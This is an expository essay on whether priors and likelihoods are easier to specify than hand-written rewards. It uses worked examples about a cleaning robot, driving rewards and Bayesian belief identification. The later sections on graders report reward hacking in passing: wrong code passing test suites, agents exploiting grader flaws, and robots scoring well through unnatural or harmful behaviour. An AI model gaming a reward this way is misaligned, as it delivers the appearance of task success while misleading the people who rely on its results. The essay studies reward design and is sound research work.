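# Whether priors and likelihoods are easier to specify than rewards

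## What has to be specified, and what "easier" could mean

An artificial agent is a program or machine that chooses actions, and somebody has to give it an aim. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, the aim is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or outcome. The agent tries to maximize that number. Such rules are hard to write well. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "often infeasible" to specify human preferences by hand. The alternative is to give the agent a probability model and let it infer how to act, or what its user wants, but somebody has to specify that model too. Researchers have argued for years about whether the model is easier to get right than a reward, partly because they mean different things by "easier".

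### A robot and a house of cards

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls a worry from her early work in robotics. Someone tells a robot to clean up a room that contains a beautifully built house of cards. The instruction doesn't specify whether the cards count as mess.

Suppose the designer writes a reward of one point for every loose object the robot puts away. The robot looks for the policy with the highest total, where a policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. The forty cards in the card house each count as a loose object, and together they are probably worth more points than everything on the floor, so the best policy under this reward starts by flattening the card house. The designer can add a penalty for that, then others for disturbing half-finished jigsaws and chess games, but each penalty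 covers only a case that somebody thought of.

On the other route, the designer specifies what the robot should believe. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the owner wants the cards kept or that she wants the table clear. Before it observes anything, it gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, called the prior, because most loose things on tables are mess. The owner then walks the long way round the table. The designer has also supplied a likelihood, which is the probability of that observation if a given hypothesis is true. Here it is 0.9 if she wants the cards kept and 0.2 if she wants the table clear. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior, the robot's probabilities after the observation.

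| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a detour | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the cards kept | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66 |
| She wants the table clear | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.41 = 0.34 |

A second detour raises 0.66 to 0.90, provided that the two detours are independent once the goal is fixed, which is a further assumption.

To decide what to do, the robot needs the posterior and a measure of how bad each mistake would be, say 50 points lost for flattening a card house she wanted and 5 for leaving one she did not. At a 0.66 probability that she wants the cards, clearing the table loses 33 points on average and leaving it loses 1.7. The robot would leave the cards alone even on its prior (15 points against 3.5), and it clears the table only when the probability that she wants them drops below 1 in 11. Much of its caution therefore comes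 from the 50 and the 5, which are reward numbers that somebody wrote. Somebody also has to write the candidate rewards that this kind of inference chooses among.

### Two uses of inference

The robot in this example performs goal inference, which means it works out what a person wants from what she does. When the hypotheses are reward functions and the evidence is behaviour, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible reward functions. The likelihood is a behaviour model, which describes how a person with given goals would act, choose or answer.

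Bajgar and colleagues use the standard behaviour model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q). Q is the total future reward the person can expect if she takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. The coefficient β sets how rational she is. She picks almost at random when β is near zero and nearly always picks the best action when it is high. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system that infers people's goals from descriptions in language, combines the same kind of likelihood with a prior under which people more often pursue goals that are close to them. Both the prior and the likelihood are modelling choices that affect the posterior. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 above follow from the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 if the detour is worth about 2.2 points more than the short way to an owner who wants the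 cards, and about 1.4 points less to one who does not. With those values fixed, doubling β raises the posterior after the first detour from 0.66 to 0.88, and halving β lowers it to 0.49.

In planning as inference, the unknown is the agent's own behaviour. The agent assumes that it will succeed and computes how probable each action is given that success. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an invented yes/no "optimality variable" to every time step and conditions on "yes" throughout. The prior consists of the probability of each action before the task is considered and a model of how the world responds. The likelihood is the probability that a step counts as optimal, given the state and the action. Suppose the robot can either tidy around the cards or sweep the table. If these actions have equal priors and optimality probabilities of 0.8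 and 0.2, it tidies around the cards with probability 0.8. The designer chose the optimality probabilities to express what they want, so the robot learns nothing about the owner from this calculation. Levine sets the likelihood equal to the exponential of the reward, which makes the reward a log-likelihood. He also notes that assuming a uniform prior over actions loses no generality, because any non-uniform prior can be folded into the reward.

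The same model can be used both to plan and to learn preferences. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) model two people who each choose between two bars. To plan, they fix Alice's preferences and infer her actions. To learn her preferences, they treat her actions as data and put a prior on the preferences. They also show how easily planning as inference goes wrong. Suppose that Alice and Bob each visit the first bar 55% of the time, and the modeller simply conditions on their meeting. Alice then goes to the first bar about 60% of the time, but if she wants to meet Bob and knows his habits, she should go there every time. The error is that conditioning on the meeting assumes Alice already knows the outcome of a future event. Their remedy expresses preferences as probabilities instead of rewards, although their own derivation shows that those probabilities can be converted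 back into rewards.

### When a reward is wrong, and when a model is wrong

A reward function is misspecified when it differs from what its designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) separates the true reward, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, from the proxy reward that the agent optimises. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the error as the proxy minus the true reward for each state and action. For the robot that flattens the card house, the proxy reward is 40 and the true reward is −50, so the error is 90. Both papers also count rewards learned from human feedback as proxies, so a learned reward can be misspecified too.

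A probability model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. In a post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this can happen. One is a mistake about which actions the person could take. Suppose the owner goes the long way round because a chair blocks the short way. She would make the detour under either hypothesis, so the robot's probability should stay at 0.3. But the robot's model treats the short way as open, so each detour increases the error, and after ten the odds that she wants the cards are above a million to one.

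Another is a mistake about what the person knows. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes she has full knowledge infers that she wanted a walk. In the robot's case, the owner brushes past the table because she has not noticed the card house her daughter built there that morning. The model assigns brushing past a probability of 0.1 if she wants the cards kept and 0.8 if she does not. This one observation lowers the probability that she wants them kept from 0.3 to 0.05, below the threshold of 1 in 11, so the robot clears the table.

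The rationality coefficient, β, can also be wrong. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback, includes a stress test in which the model uses β = 5 for people's comparisons while the simulated answers come from β = 0.01. When two options differ by one unit of reward, the Boltzmann formula gives a 99% chance of choosing the better one at β = 5 and about a 50% chance at β = 0.01.

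We judge a reward by how well it matches someone's wishes, and a model by how well it matches a process in the world that produces data. Proponents of specifying priors and likelihoods build their argument on this difference.

### Has the problem moved or shrunk?

Sceptics reply that the data do not show which of a person's actions were mistakes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the problem of finding any reasonable account of what a person wants would remain wide open even with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. A perfectly accurate model of her behaviour only reproduces what she would do. To do better, a system has to know which of her actions were mistakes, and it can learn this only from the part of the model that describes her errors. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair,"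 Christiano writes, and he doubts that it is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning does not supply an error model, because it grades models by accuracy, which does not measure which parts of a decision were good.

The behaviour models in use are crude by this standard. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* names the three most common (perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the related causal entropy maximisation) and counts all of them as misspecified, because the real link between preferences and behaviour is much more complex. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier work on modelling human feedback holds the person's policy fixed over time, which is also wrong because people learn.

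Proponents argue that a model can be wrong and still be workable. Steinhardt and Evans grant that any record of human behaviour is a potential source of data. Christiano himself sees the chance to start empirical work today as a major advantage, and he accepts that simple error models are roughly right in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another. Unlike a reward function on its own, a model also predicts observations, so it can be tested against data. Statisticians do this with posterior predictive checks, in which they simulate data from a fitted model and look for differences from the real data.

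Bajgar and colleagues offer a small example of such checking. They fitted several methods to expert play of the video game Pong, then scored each on the probability it gave to expert moves it had not seen. Their own method reached an average log-likelihood of −2.09, against −14.81 for plain imitation (closer to zero is better), a difference not visible in the game results, where the two played about equally well. However, a better score did not always mean better play. An older Bayesian method, AVRIL, scored −8.79, better than imitation, yet lost at Pong on average, with very uneven results between runs. A larger limitation is that the test could not show whether the behaviour model fits people, because the Pong expert was itself a program that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula, which the model assumes. The test could only reveal poor approximations.

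On this evidence, the proponents are right about prediction, where data can improve a model and reveal its faults. Christiano's objection is about how to distinguish a person's goals from her errors, and predicting held-out actions more accurately does not show how to do that.

### Four questions inside "easier"

If "easier" means having less to write by hand, the reward was easier to specify for the cleaning robot. It took one line, while the inference required a list of candidate goals, a prior, a likelihood for each goal, and a measure of how bad each of two mistakes would be. Inverse reinforcement learning also usually assumes that the person's possible actions and their effects are already known.

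Data can replace some of the designer's guesses. A designer who films many owners can estimate how often people walk round tables instead of guessing 0.9. Other assumptions can't be checked on film. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on mental processes that the algorithm never observes, so whoever picks the software that labels his actions decides this in advance. Some of what designers once had to write is now easy to get from a language model. By 2024, Dragan could ask Google's Gemini about the house of cards and get the right answer, that the owner probably cares about it. But she still lacked a way to turn that knowledge into the system's objective, and she found that a change of wording could flip a model's answer to a moral question.

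In the card house example, detecting the error depends more on the kind of data than on the amount. Ten detours out of ten fit a model that predicts nine, so the blocked path stays hidden however long the robot watches on days with a card house. The error shows up in the first few days without one, when the owner still takes the long way round and the model doesn't predict it. Some questions can't be settled by any amount of behaviour, because several reward functions can explain the same actions equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, in which case statisticians say the reward is not identifiable.

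The harm from an undetected error is usually measured as regret, the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists as open problems whether anyone can bound the regret that a given misspecification causes, and how that regret depends on how hard the agent optimises. In the robot's case, two mistakes in the same behaviour model lead to very different losses. If the owner wanted a clear table, the mistake about the blocked path loses 5 points for the clutter, and she can clear the table herself tomorrow. The mistake about the card house, which she had not noticed, loses 50 points, and the robot cannot undo the damage.

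## Hand-written driving rewards and how they are checked

Researchers who train driving programs by reinforcement learning usually write the reward by hand, as a weighted sum of terms such as progress, speed, comfort and collisions. They have to choose both the terms and the weights without an agreed measure of good driving to copy. People can check a reward, sometimes with only pencil and paper, but they can't test it against a log of traffic.

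In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 papers and examined ten in detail, writing to the papers' authors for missing details. The team applied eight sanity checks. Some failures show a fault in the reward, while others are only warnings.

| Check | A failure is a | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | fault | 13 of 19 pay for a way of driving; of the 8 examined in detail, none gives a guarantee |
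| Does it rank two trips differently from people? | fault | 7 of 9 |
| Does it accept more risk than people do? | fault | 9 of 9 |
| Can the agent learn a loophole? | fault | no catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Is an outcome that matters missing? | warning | no count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | warning | no count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | warning | 8 of 8 who described their process |
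| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | warning | 9 of 10 |

### Rewards for a way of driving

Reward shaping means adding rewards that hint at how to do a task. Designers of driving agents are strongly tempted to do this, because an agent that earns nothing until it finishes a trip may never learn to finish one. So they add small rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other cars or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably. In one of the papers, about a racing game, the car did not take the best line because it earned rewards for staying in the middle of the track.

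A designer can shape a reward safely by giving every state a score Φ and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future reward. With γ = 1, the additions along a route sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so a car gains nothing from them by driving in circles, whereas a plain bonus for forward movement would reward every lap. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that over an infinite horizon such additions preserve the reward's ranking of all behaviours that share the same starting conditions.

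Cruder reward terms are still used. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for jerky steering and a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car can get even while parked.

### Arriving, crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues imagined two trips to check whether rewards rank them as people would. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the other it stays parked. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car, but of the nine rewards for which the researchers could calculate totals, seven give the crash the higher one. The mistake is easy to make. If a reward gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and subtracts 4 points for a crash, crashing halfway scores 5 − 4 = 1 point, while staying parked scores 0.

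The other two rewards rank these trips correctly but would lead an agent to accept far too much risk. A toy reward shows how to calculate the risk an agent would accept. Suppose arriving is worth +1, crashing −10 and staying parked 0. If the probability of a crash is q, driving is worth (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q on average. This is above 0 when q is below 1/11, so the agent prefers driving to staying parked at any crash risk under about 9%, the same threshold as the cleaning robot's.

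Knox and colleagues convert this point of indifference into a distance. At a risk of 1 in 11, the car completes ten trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the usual distance, so the car travels 10.5 trip lengths per crash, or 105 km if each trip is 10 km. A designer who wanted a million kilometres between crashes would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about 100,000, which few people would guess from the numbers.

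For a human standard, the researchers turned to American crash statistics and a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. The most cautious of them would approve a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. (The racing game is among the nine, and real-world safety standards don't apply to it.)

One objection to a huge crash penalty is that a car still learning to drive will learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. I don't think the objection justifies leaving the final penalty low.

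 The objection concerns how to train the car, and the reward still has to describe what its designer wants once training is over.

The same test applies to newer work. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives the car 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If these were the only terms and a parked car earned 0, the car would score higher on average by setting off than by staying parked as long as its risk of hitting a vehicle was below 71% (25/35), or its risk of hitting a pedestrian was below 62.5% (25/40). The full reward also has terms for speed, progress and jerk, and safe reinforcement learning often limits risk by means outside the reward, so these percentages do not predict how the car would drive.

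Some driving scores use multiplication so that progress can't make up for a serious safety violation. *DriveCritic* (2025) describes EPDMS, a rule-based score for a few seconds of driving, which multiplies penalties for safety violations by a weighted average of scores for progress, comfort and similar qualities. A serious violation sets the whole product to zero. But zero is also the lowest possible score, so a crash can't be penalised more heavily. If a parked car scored 0.5 and a good drive 1, an agent trained to maximise the average score would drive rather than stay parked whenever the risk of a crash was below one half.

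### Thirty practitioners and four numbers

Driving rewards might be bad simply because driving is complicated. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave a much simpler task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. In the task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

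A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the real goal. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 were, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

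Most participants had ranked the four states from worst to best and forgotten that rewards add up. One gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. The ranking looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is never to leave the water. An agent that stays there drinking collects 0.3 at every step, or 60 points in all. If it sets out for food nine steps away, it has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it gets there.

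The study also tested for overfitting, meaning here that a reward suits one learning algorithm or its settings and does badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The criterion was broad, since participants met it if any reward they had discarded did clearly better than the one they submitted with any one of three standard algorithms. A separate experiment without participants is stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the real task, then changed only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

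This matters because people usually check a reward by training an agent and watching it. If the agent does well, the reward may be right, or it may happen to suit the algorithm used to train the agent. Booth and colleagues could tell the difference because their task had a known measure of success, which driving lacks.

### Scoring a reward against someone's choices

Newer methods check a reward against people's comparisons of outcomes. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how closely a reward matches a person's ranking of the two behaviours in each pair. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1 and can be computed without training an agent or knowing the true reward.

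Their driving example also shows that the coefficient can be fairly high even when a person and a reward disagree about how much risk of crashing is acceptable. The reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing is worth 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked but otherwise agrees with the reward. The four options make six pairs, and the person and the reward agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

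In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's choices, and six also saw the coefficient after each change. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With so few people and standard errors of 18 and 20 points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Setting the weights was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) automates some of this work by keeping every set of weights that fits a person's answers so far and using further comparisons to rule more of them out.

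All such checks depend on which situations people compare. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for roads on which a proposed reward would make the car misbehave, so that the designer can correct it before deployment. One of the roads it found had only two other vehicles, and the car crashed there. A designer picking roads that look difficult would probably have passed it over. But the experiments used a simulated designer with a known true reward, so they don't show how well real people would make the corrections.

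People can also misjudge what they see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a robot on it in simulation and revises it. Two of the researchers watched videos of the results and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own scores at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but at only 0.26 for tasks with a humanoid robot. Video also may not show how hard a robot presses. One robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

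The benchmark's hand-written rewards also had faults. For walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much.

### Checking graders before and during training

Many current rewards are programs that grade answers, such as the test suites used to train language models to write code. These programs are easier to audit than a driving reward because a correct solution often exists for comparison. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2 and for 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE. Repairs also need checking, because 61.9% of the extra tests that language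 models wrote to close such gaps rejected the correct solution.

Errors of this kind don't average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that training tolerates a fair amount of random error, but a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. In that paper's experiment, though, the share of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat during training and the model still improved, which suggests that a flaw in a grader does little harm until the agent starts to exploit it.

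Graders can also be too strict. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends first running an untrained model's attempts through the grader to see whether it rejects anything the task requires. When the researchers tested their own rules this way, 26 of the 71 successful attempts marked as violations were legitimate. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) advises testing graders on large numbers of odd inputs before training, as software testers do.

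Even so, training turns up faults that earlier audits miss. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 task repositories during the training run, although its developers had audited the tasks beforehand. Some tasks were broken, and others gave away the answer, in one case through the names of hidden tests. Rewards can be repaired, but the developers had to keep looking for faults while the agent was already learning from the faulty versions.

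### Judgement or recorded data

When the relevant events are rare, checking a reward against a person's judgement of outcomes can take much less effort than checking a likelihood against recorded data. A person can judge in a minute, without any crash data, whether a crash is worse than staying parked. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once in a million kilometres, someone has to drive it about three million kilometres without a crash. Where records are plentiful, the likelihood is easier to check, because a computer can score a model on another million ordinary lane changes with almost no effort, while every further judgement takes up a person's time.

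People's judgements of outcomes also come closer to showing what they want than accurate predictions of their behaviour, which Christiano objects don't show this. In this respect, rewards can be checked better than priors and likelihoods, provided that the person can see the relevant outcome and somebody thinks to ask about it.

Designers can also use human judgements to tune a reward. *DriveJudge* (2026) collects human verdicts on driving clips and adjusts the thresholds of the EPDMS rules to match them, reaching 93.8% agreement. That figure overstates how well the rules match human judgement, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same clips and switched off rules that would have penalised driving the annotators called reasonable. With enough verdicts, a designer can fit the entire reward to them, as developers of language models do.

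Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the hand-written reward as data. Their agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that works in the situations she had in mind, infers what she might want, and acts cautiously where those possibilities conflict. This would help with the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study that worked when food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart. The method also requires a likelihood, in this case a model of which rewards designers write when they want a given thing. Five of the study's 30 participants wrote rewards that failed even when food and water were close together, and an agent whose model assumes that designers get the easy cases right would misjudge what those five wanted.

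## Rewards rewritten as likelihoods, and likelihoods replaced by losses

A short formula turns any reward with an upper limit into a likelihood. Some statisticians find likelihoods so hard to write that they use a loss instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed. If either rewards or likelihoods were inherently easier to specify, one of these translations should save work.

### From a reward to a probability

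In planning as inference, Levine's optimality variable, written O, equals 1 when a time step is optimal. Its likelihood is the exponential of the reward:

p(O = 1 | state, action) = exp(reward).

A step with a reward of 0 is then certain to count as optimal, while a reward of −1 gives a probability of 0.37 and −2 gives 0.14. A positive reward would give a probability above one, so rewards must be zero or negative. This is a mild restriction, because the designer can subtract the largest possible reward from every reward without changing what the agent does.

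A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions. Its prior probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses to them. Conditioning on O = 1 at every step multiplies this by exp(reward) once per step. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

p(trajectory | O = 1 throughout) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(total reward).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last step is to divide by the sum over all trajectories.

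Suppose nothing in the room happens by chance and the cleaning robot has three possible trajectories, all equally probable before it considers its task.

| What the robot does | Total reward | exp(reward) | Posterior (divided by the sum, 1.503) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies around the cards | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Leaves the room alone | −1 | 0.368 | 0.24 |
| Sweeps the table | −2 | 0.135 | 0.09 |

The best trajectory is also the most probable, so a robot that follows the most probable plan behaves like an ordinary planner. But a robot that samples its behaviour from the posterior sweeps the table in about one room in eleven, even though it has a better option every time.

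How often it does this depends on the size of the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can double every reward without changing the best policy. In this model, doubling them to 0, −2 and −4 cuts the chance of sweeping from 9% to 1.6%. Levine describes a common version of the model with a temperature, a number that divides every reward. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent's behaviour approaches that of an ordinary reward maximiser. So the designer has to choose the scale of the rewards as well as their relative sizes, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require.

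Levine argues for the translation mostly on computational grounds. It lets engineers apply approximate inference methods to planning problems, and it makes agents explore, because they keep trying actions that look slightly worse. He thinks the framework might one day make reward design more systematic, but leaves that to future work.

### Moving an error from the reward to the prior

A designer can fold a prior over actions into the reward, or move a preference from the reward into the prior. The posterior depends only on the product of the prior and exp(reward), so the robot will behave exactly as before. The numbers in this table are, in order, for tidying around the cards, leaving the room alone and sweeping the table.

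| Where the preference sits | Prior | Reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, −1, −2 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Half in each | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0, −0.5, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| In the prior | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

Suppose the owner treasures her card house, so a 9% chance of losing it is far too high. An engineer who watches the robot can see how often it sweeps the table, but not whether the designer set the reward or the prior for sweeping too high. Correcting either number works equally well. A designer who doesn't know how bad it is to flatten a card house also doesn't know the right prior probability of flattening one.

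The same product appears elsewhere. When developers tune a language model on human comparisons and penalize it for drifting from the original model, the original model serves as the prior. Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, represents goals directly as prior probabilities of outcomes.

Whether a preference is in the reward or the prior starts to matter when someone changes one factor and leaves the other alone. If an engineer halves the temperature, the robot with the preference in its reward sweeps 1.6% of tables, while the robot with the preference in its prior still sweeps 9%, because it has no reward differences to magnify. If she gives the second robot a new task but keeps its old prior, its reluctance to sweep carries over to the new task.

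A designer can also estimate the prior from films of human cleaners. More film would show whether the prior describes what cleaners do, but not whether this owner wants her robot to do the same.

### Beliefs that choices do not reveal

Decision theory has a closely related exchange, in which the probabilities belong to states of the world instead of the agent's own trajectories. Utilities are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for someone. An option's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the option's outcome in that state.

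*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) explains why choices can't reveal a person's probabilities when utility depends on the state as well as on what the person receives. Any other set of probabilities in which no state has probability zero fits the same choices if the utilities are rescaled to match. For example, if a state's probability is doubled, the utilities in that state are halved. The product of probability and utility then stays the same in every state, so each option's expected utility and every choice stay the same too. Even a complete record of someone's choices among bets therefore reveals only these products.

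Tsakas illustrates this with a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She values money far more if he recovers, because she can spend it with him, so she will pay at most $10,000 for a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will wrongly conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. Her choice fits her real belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well.

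The cleaning robot has the same ambiguity. It has a prior of 0.3 that the owner wants her cards kept, and losses of 50 and 5. A second robot with a prior of 0.6 and losses of 25 and 8.75 has the same expected losses, 15 points for clearing the table and 3.5 for leaving it. More evidence doesn't separate the two robots, because each detour by the owner multiplies their products of prior and loss by the same likelihoods. After one detour, clearing the table has about 19 times the expected loss of leaving it for both robots, and they will make the same choices however long they watch.

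Some theorists see no problem, since all the versions predict the same choices. Tsakas answers that people also use beliefs for other purposes. The husband's employer might want to renew his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and would be badly misled by the 90% inferred from the wife's insurance decision. Savage, one of the founders of the theory, admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

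Tsakas proposes a different kind of question. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo, and his wife believes his chance of recovery is 30% with the drug and 10% without it. An experimenter asks her to make two bets on whether he had the placebo, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he doesn't. Her feelings about his health no longer distort the odds, because within each bet his health is the same whichever side wins. If she is consistent, she puts the chance that he had the placebo at 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. The known 50% chance of a placebo must be the average of these two figures, weighted by her probabilities of recovery and paralysis, so her overall probability of recovery is 20%. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.50, or 10%, which is the belief that couldn't be inferred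 from the insurance policy.

This works only if she doesn't care which group he was in once she knows how he fared. Tsakas grants that the experimenter can't test this assumption. But the experimenter can choose a side question for which the assumption is plausible, instead of assuming that a wife has no stake in her husband's recovery.

The robot's designer is better off in one respect, because she can read the prior in the robot's code and compare it with a survey of owners. If 60 owners out of 100 want their card houses kept, the prior of 0.3 is wrong. The survey doesn't show whether the losses should be 50 and 5, so she would have to ask the owners about those separately.

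### Optimism about luck

So far, nothing in the robot's world has happened by chance. When outcomes are partly random, translating rewards into likelihoods can introduce an error that was not in the reward.

Suppose the robot can leave the card house where it is, for a reward of −1 because the table stays cluttered, or carry it to a shelf. If the robot carries it, the card house is equally likely to arrive intact, for a reward of 0, or collapse, for a reward of −50. The expected reward for carrying it is −25, so a sensible planner leaves it where it is.

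Conditioning on O = 1 gives a different answer. In Levine's derivation, the value of an action under exact conditioning is its reward plus the logarithm of the average of exp(future value). For carrying the card house, this is log(0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e⁻⁵⁰), or about −0.69, which is higher than the other action's value of −1. With equal priors on the two actions, the robot carries the card house 58% of the time.

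A bigger penalty doesn't help here, although it worked for the driving rewards. If the designer changes the penalty from −50 to −5,000, the value of carrying the card house is still −0.69, because the collapse already contributed almost nothing to the average.

This happens because conditioning on success changes the robot's beliefs about the world as well as about its own actions. If the robot succeeded, the card house almost certainly did not collapse, so the posterior contains hardly any collapses. Levine describes this as an agent that assumes it has some control over how the world responds, but is penalized when the odds it assumes depart from the real ones. Tolpin and Dobkin's example of the two bars contains a similar mistake.

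Levine's repair is to hold the world fixed and let only the policy vary. It takes three steps.

1. Write down the distribution of trajectories that a policy would really produce, using the true probabilities of the world's responses.
2. Measure how far this distribution is from the target, p(trajectory) × exp(total reward), with the KL divergence. This is the average, over trajectories from the first distribution, of the difference between the two log-probabilities, and it is zero when the distributions are equal.
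3. Choose the policy that makes the divergence as small as possible.

The world's probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. The policy then maximises the average total reward plus its own entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. An action's value becomes its reward plus the plain average of future value. Carrying the card house is now worth −25, and the robot does it about four times in a hundred billion.

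This is a case of variational inference, in which statisticians approximate a posterior by the closest member of a restricted family. The restriction here is that the robot can choose its actions but not their chance outcomes. Neither the reward nor the model of the world includes this restriction, so a designer who specifies both correctly and applies Bayes' rule exactly still gets the reckless robot. She has to know about the problem and add the restriction herself.

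### Losses in place of likelihoods

Statisticians who want to avoid likelihoods have a different complaint. A researcher may want to know only a median, but Bayes' rule requires a probability model of the complete data, and the usual justification for the rule also requires that model to be true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, propose that she should write down only what she cares about. She chooses a loss, l(θ, x), for how badly a candidate answer θ fits an observation x, and updates by the rule

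posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−l(θ, x)).

With a reward equal to minus the loss, this has the same form as Levine's posterior over trajectories.

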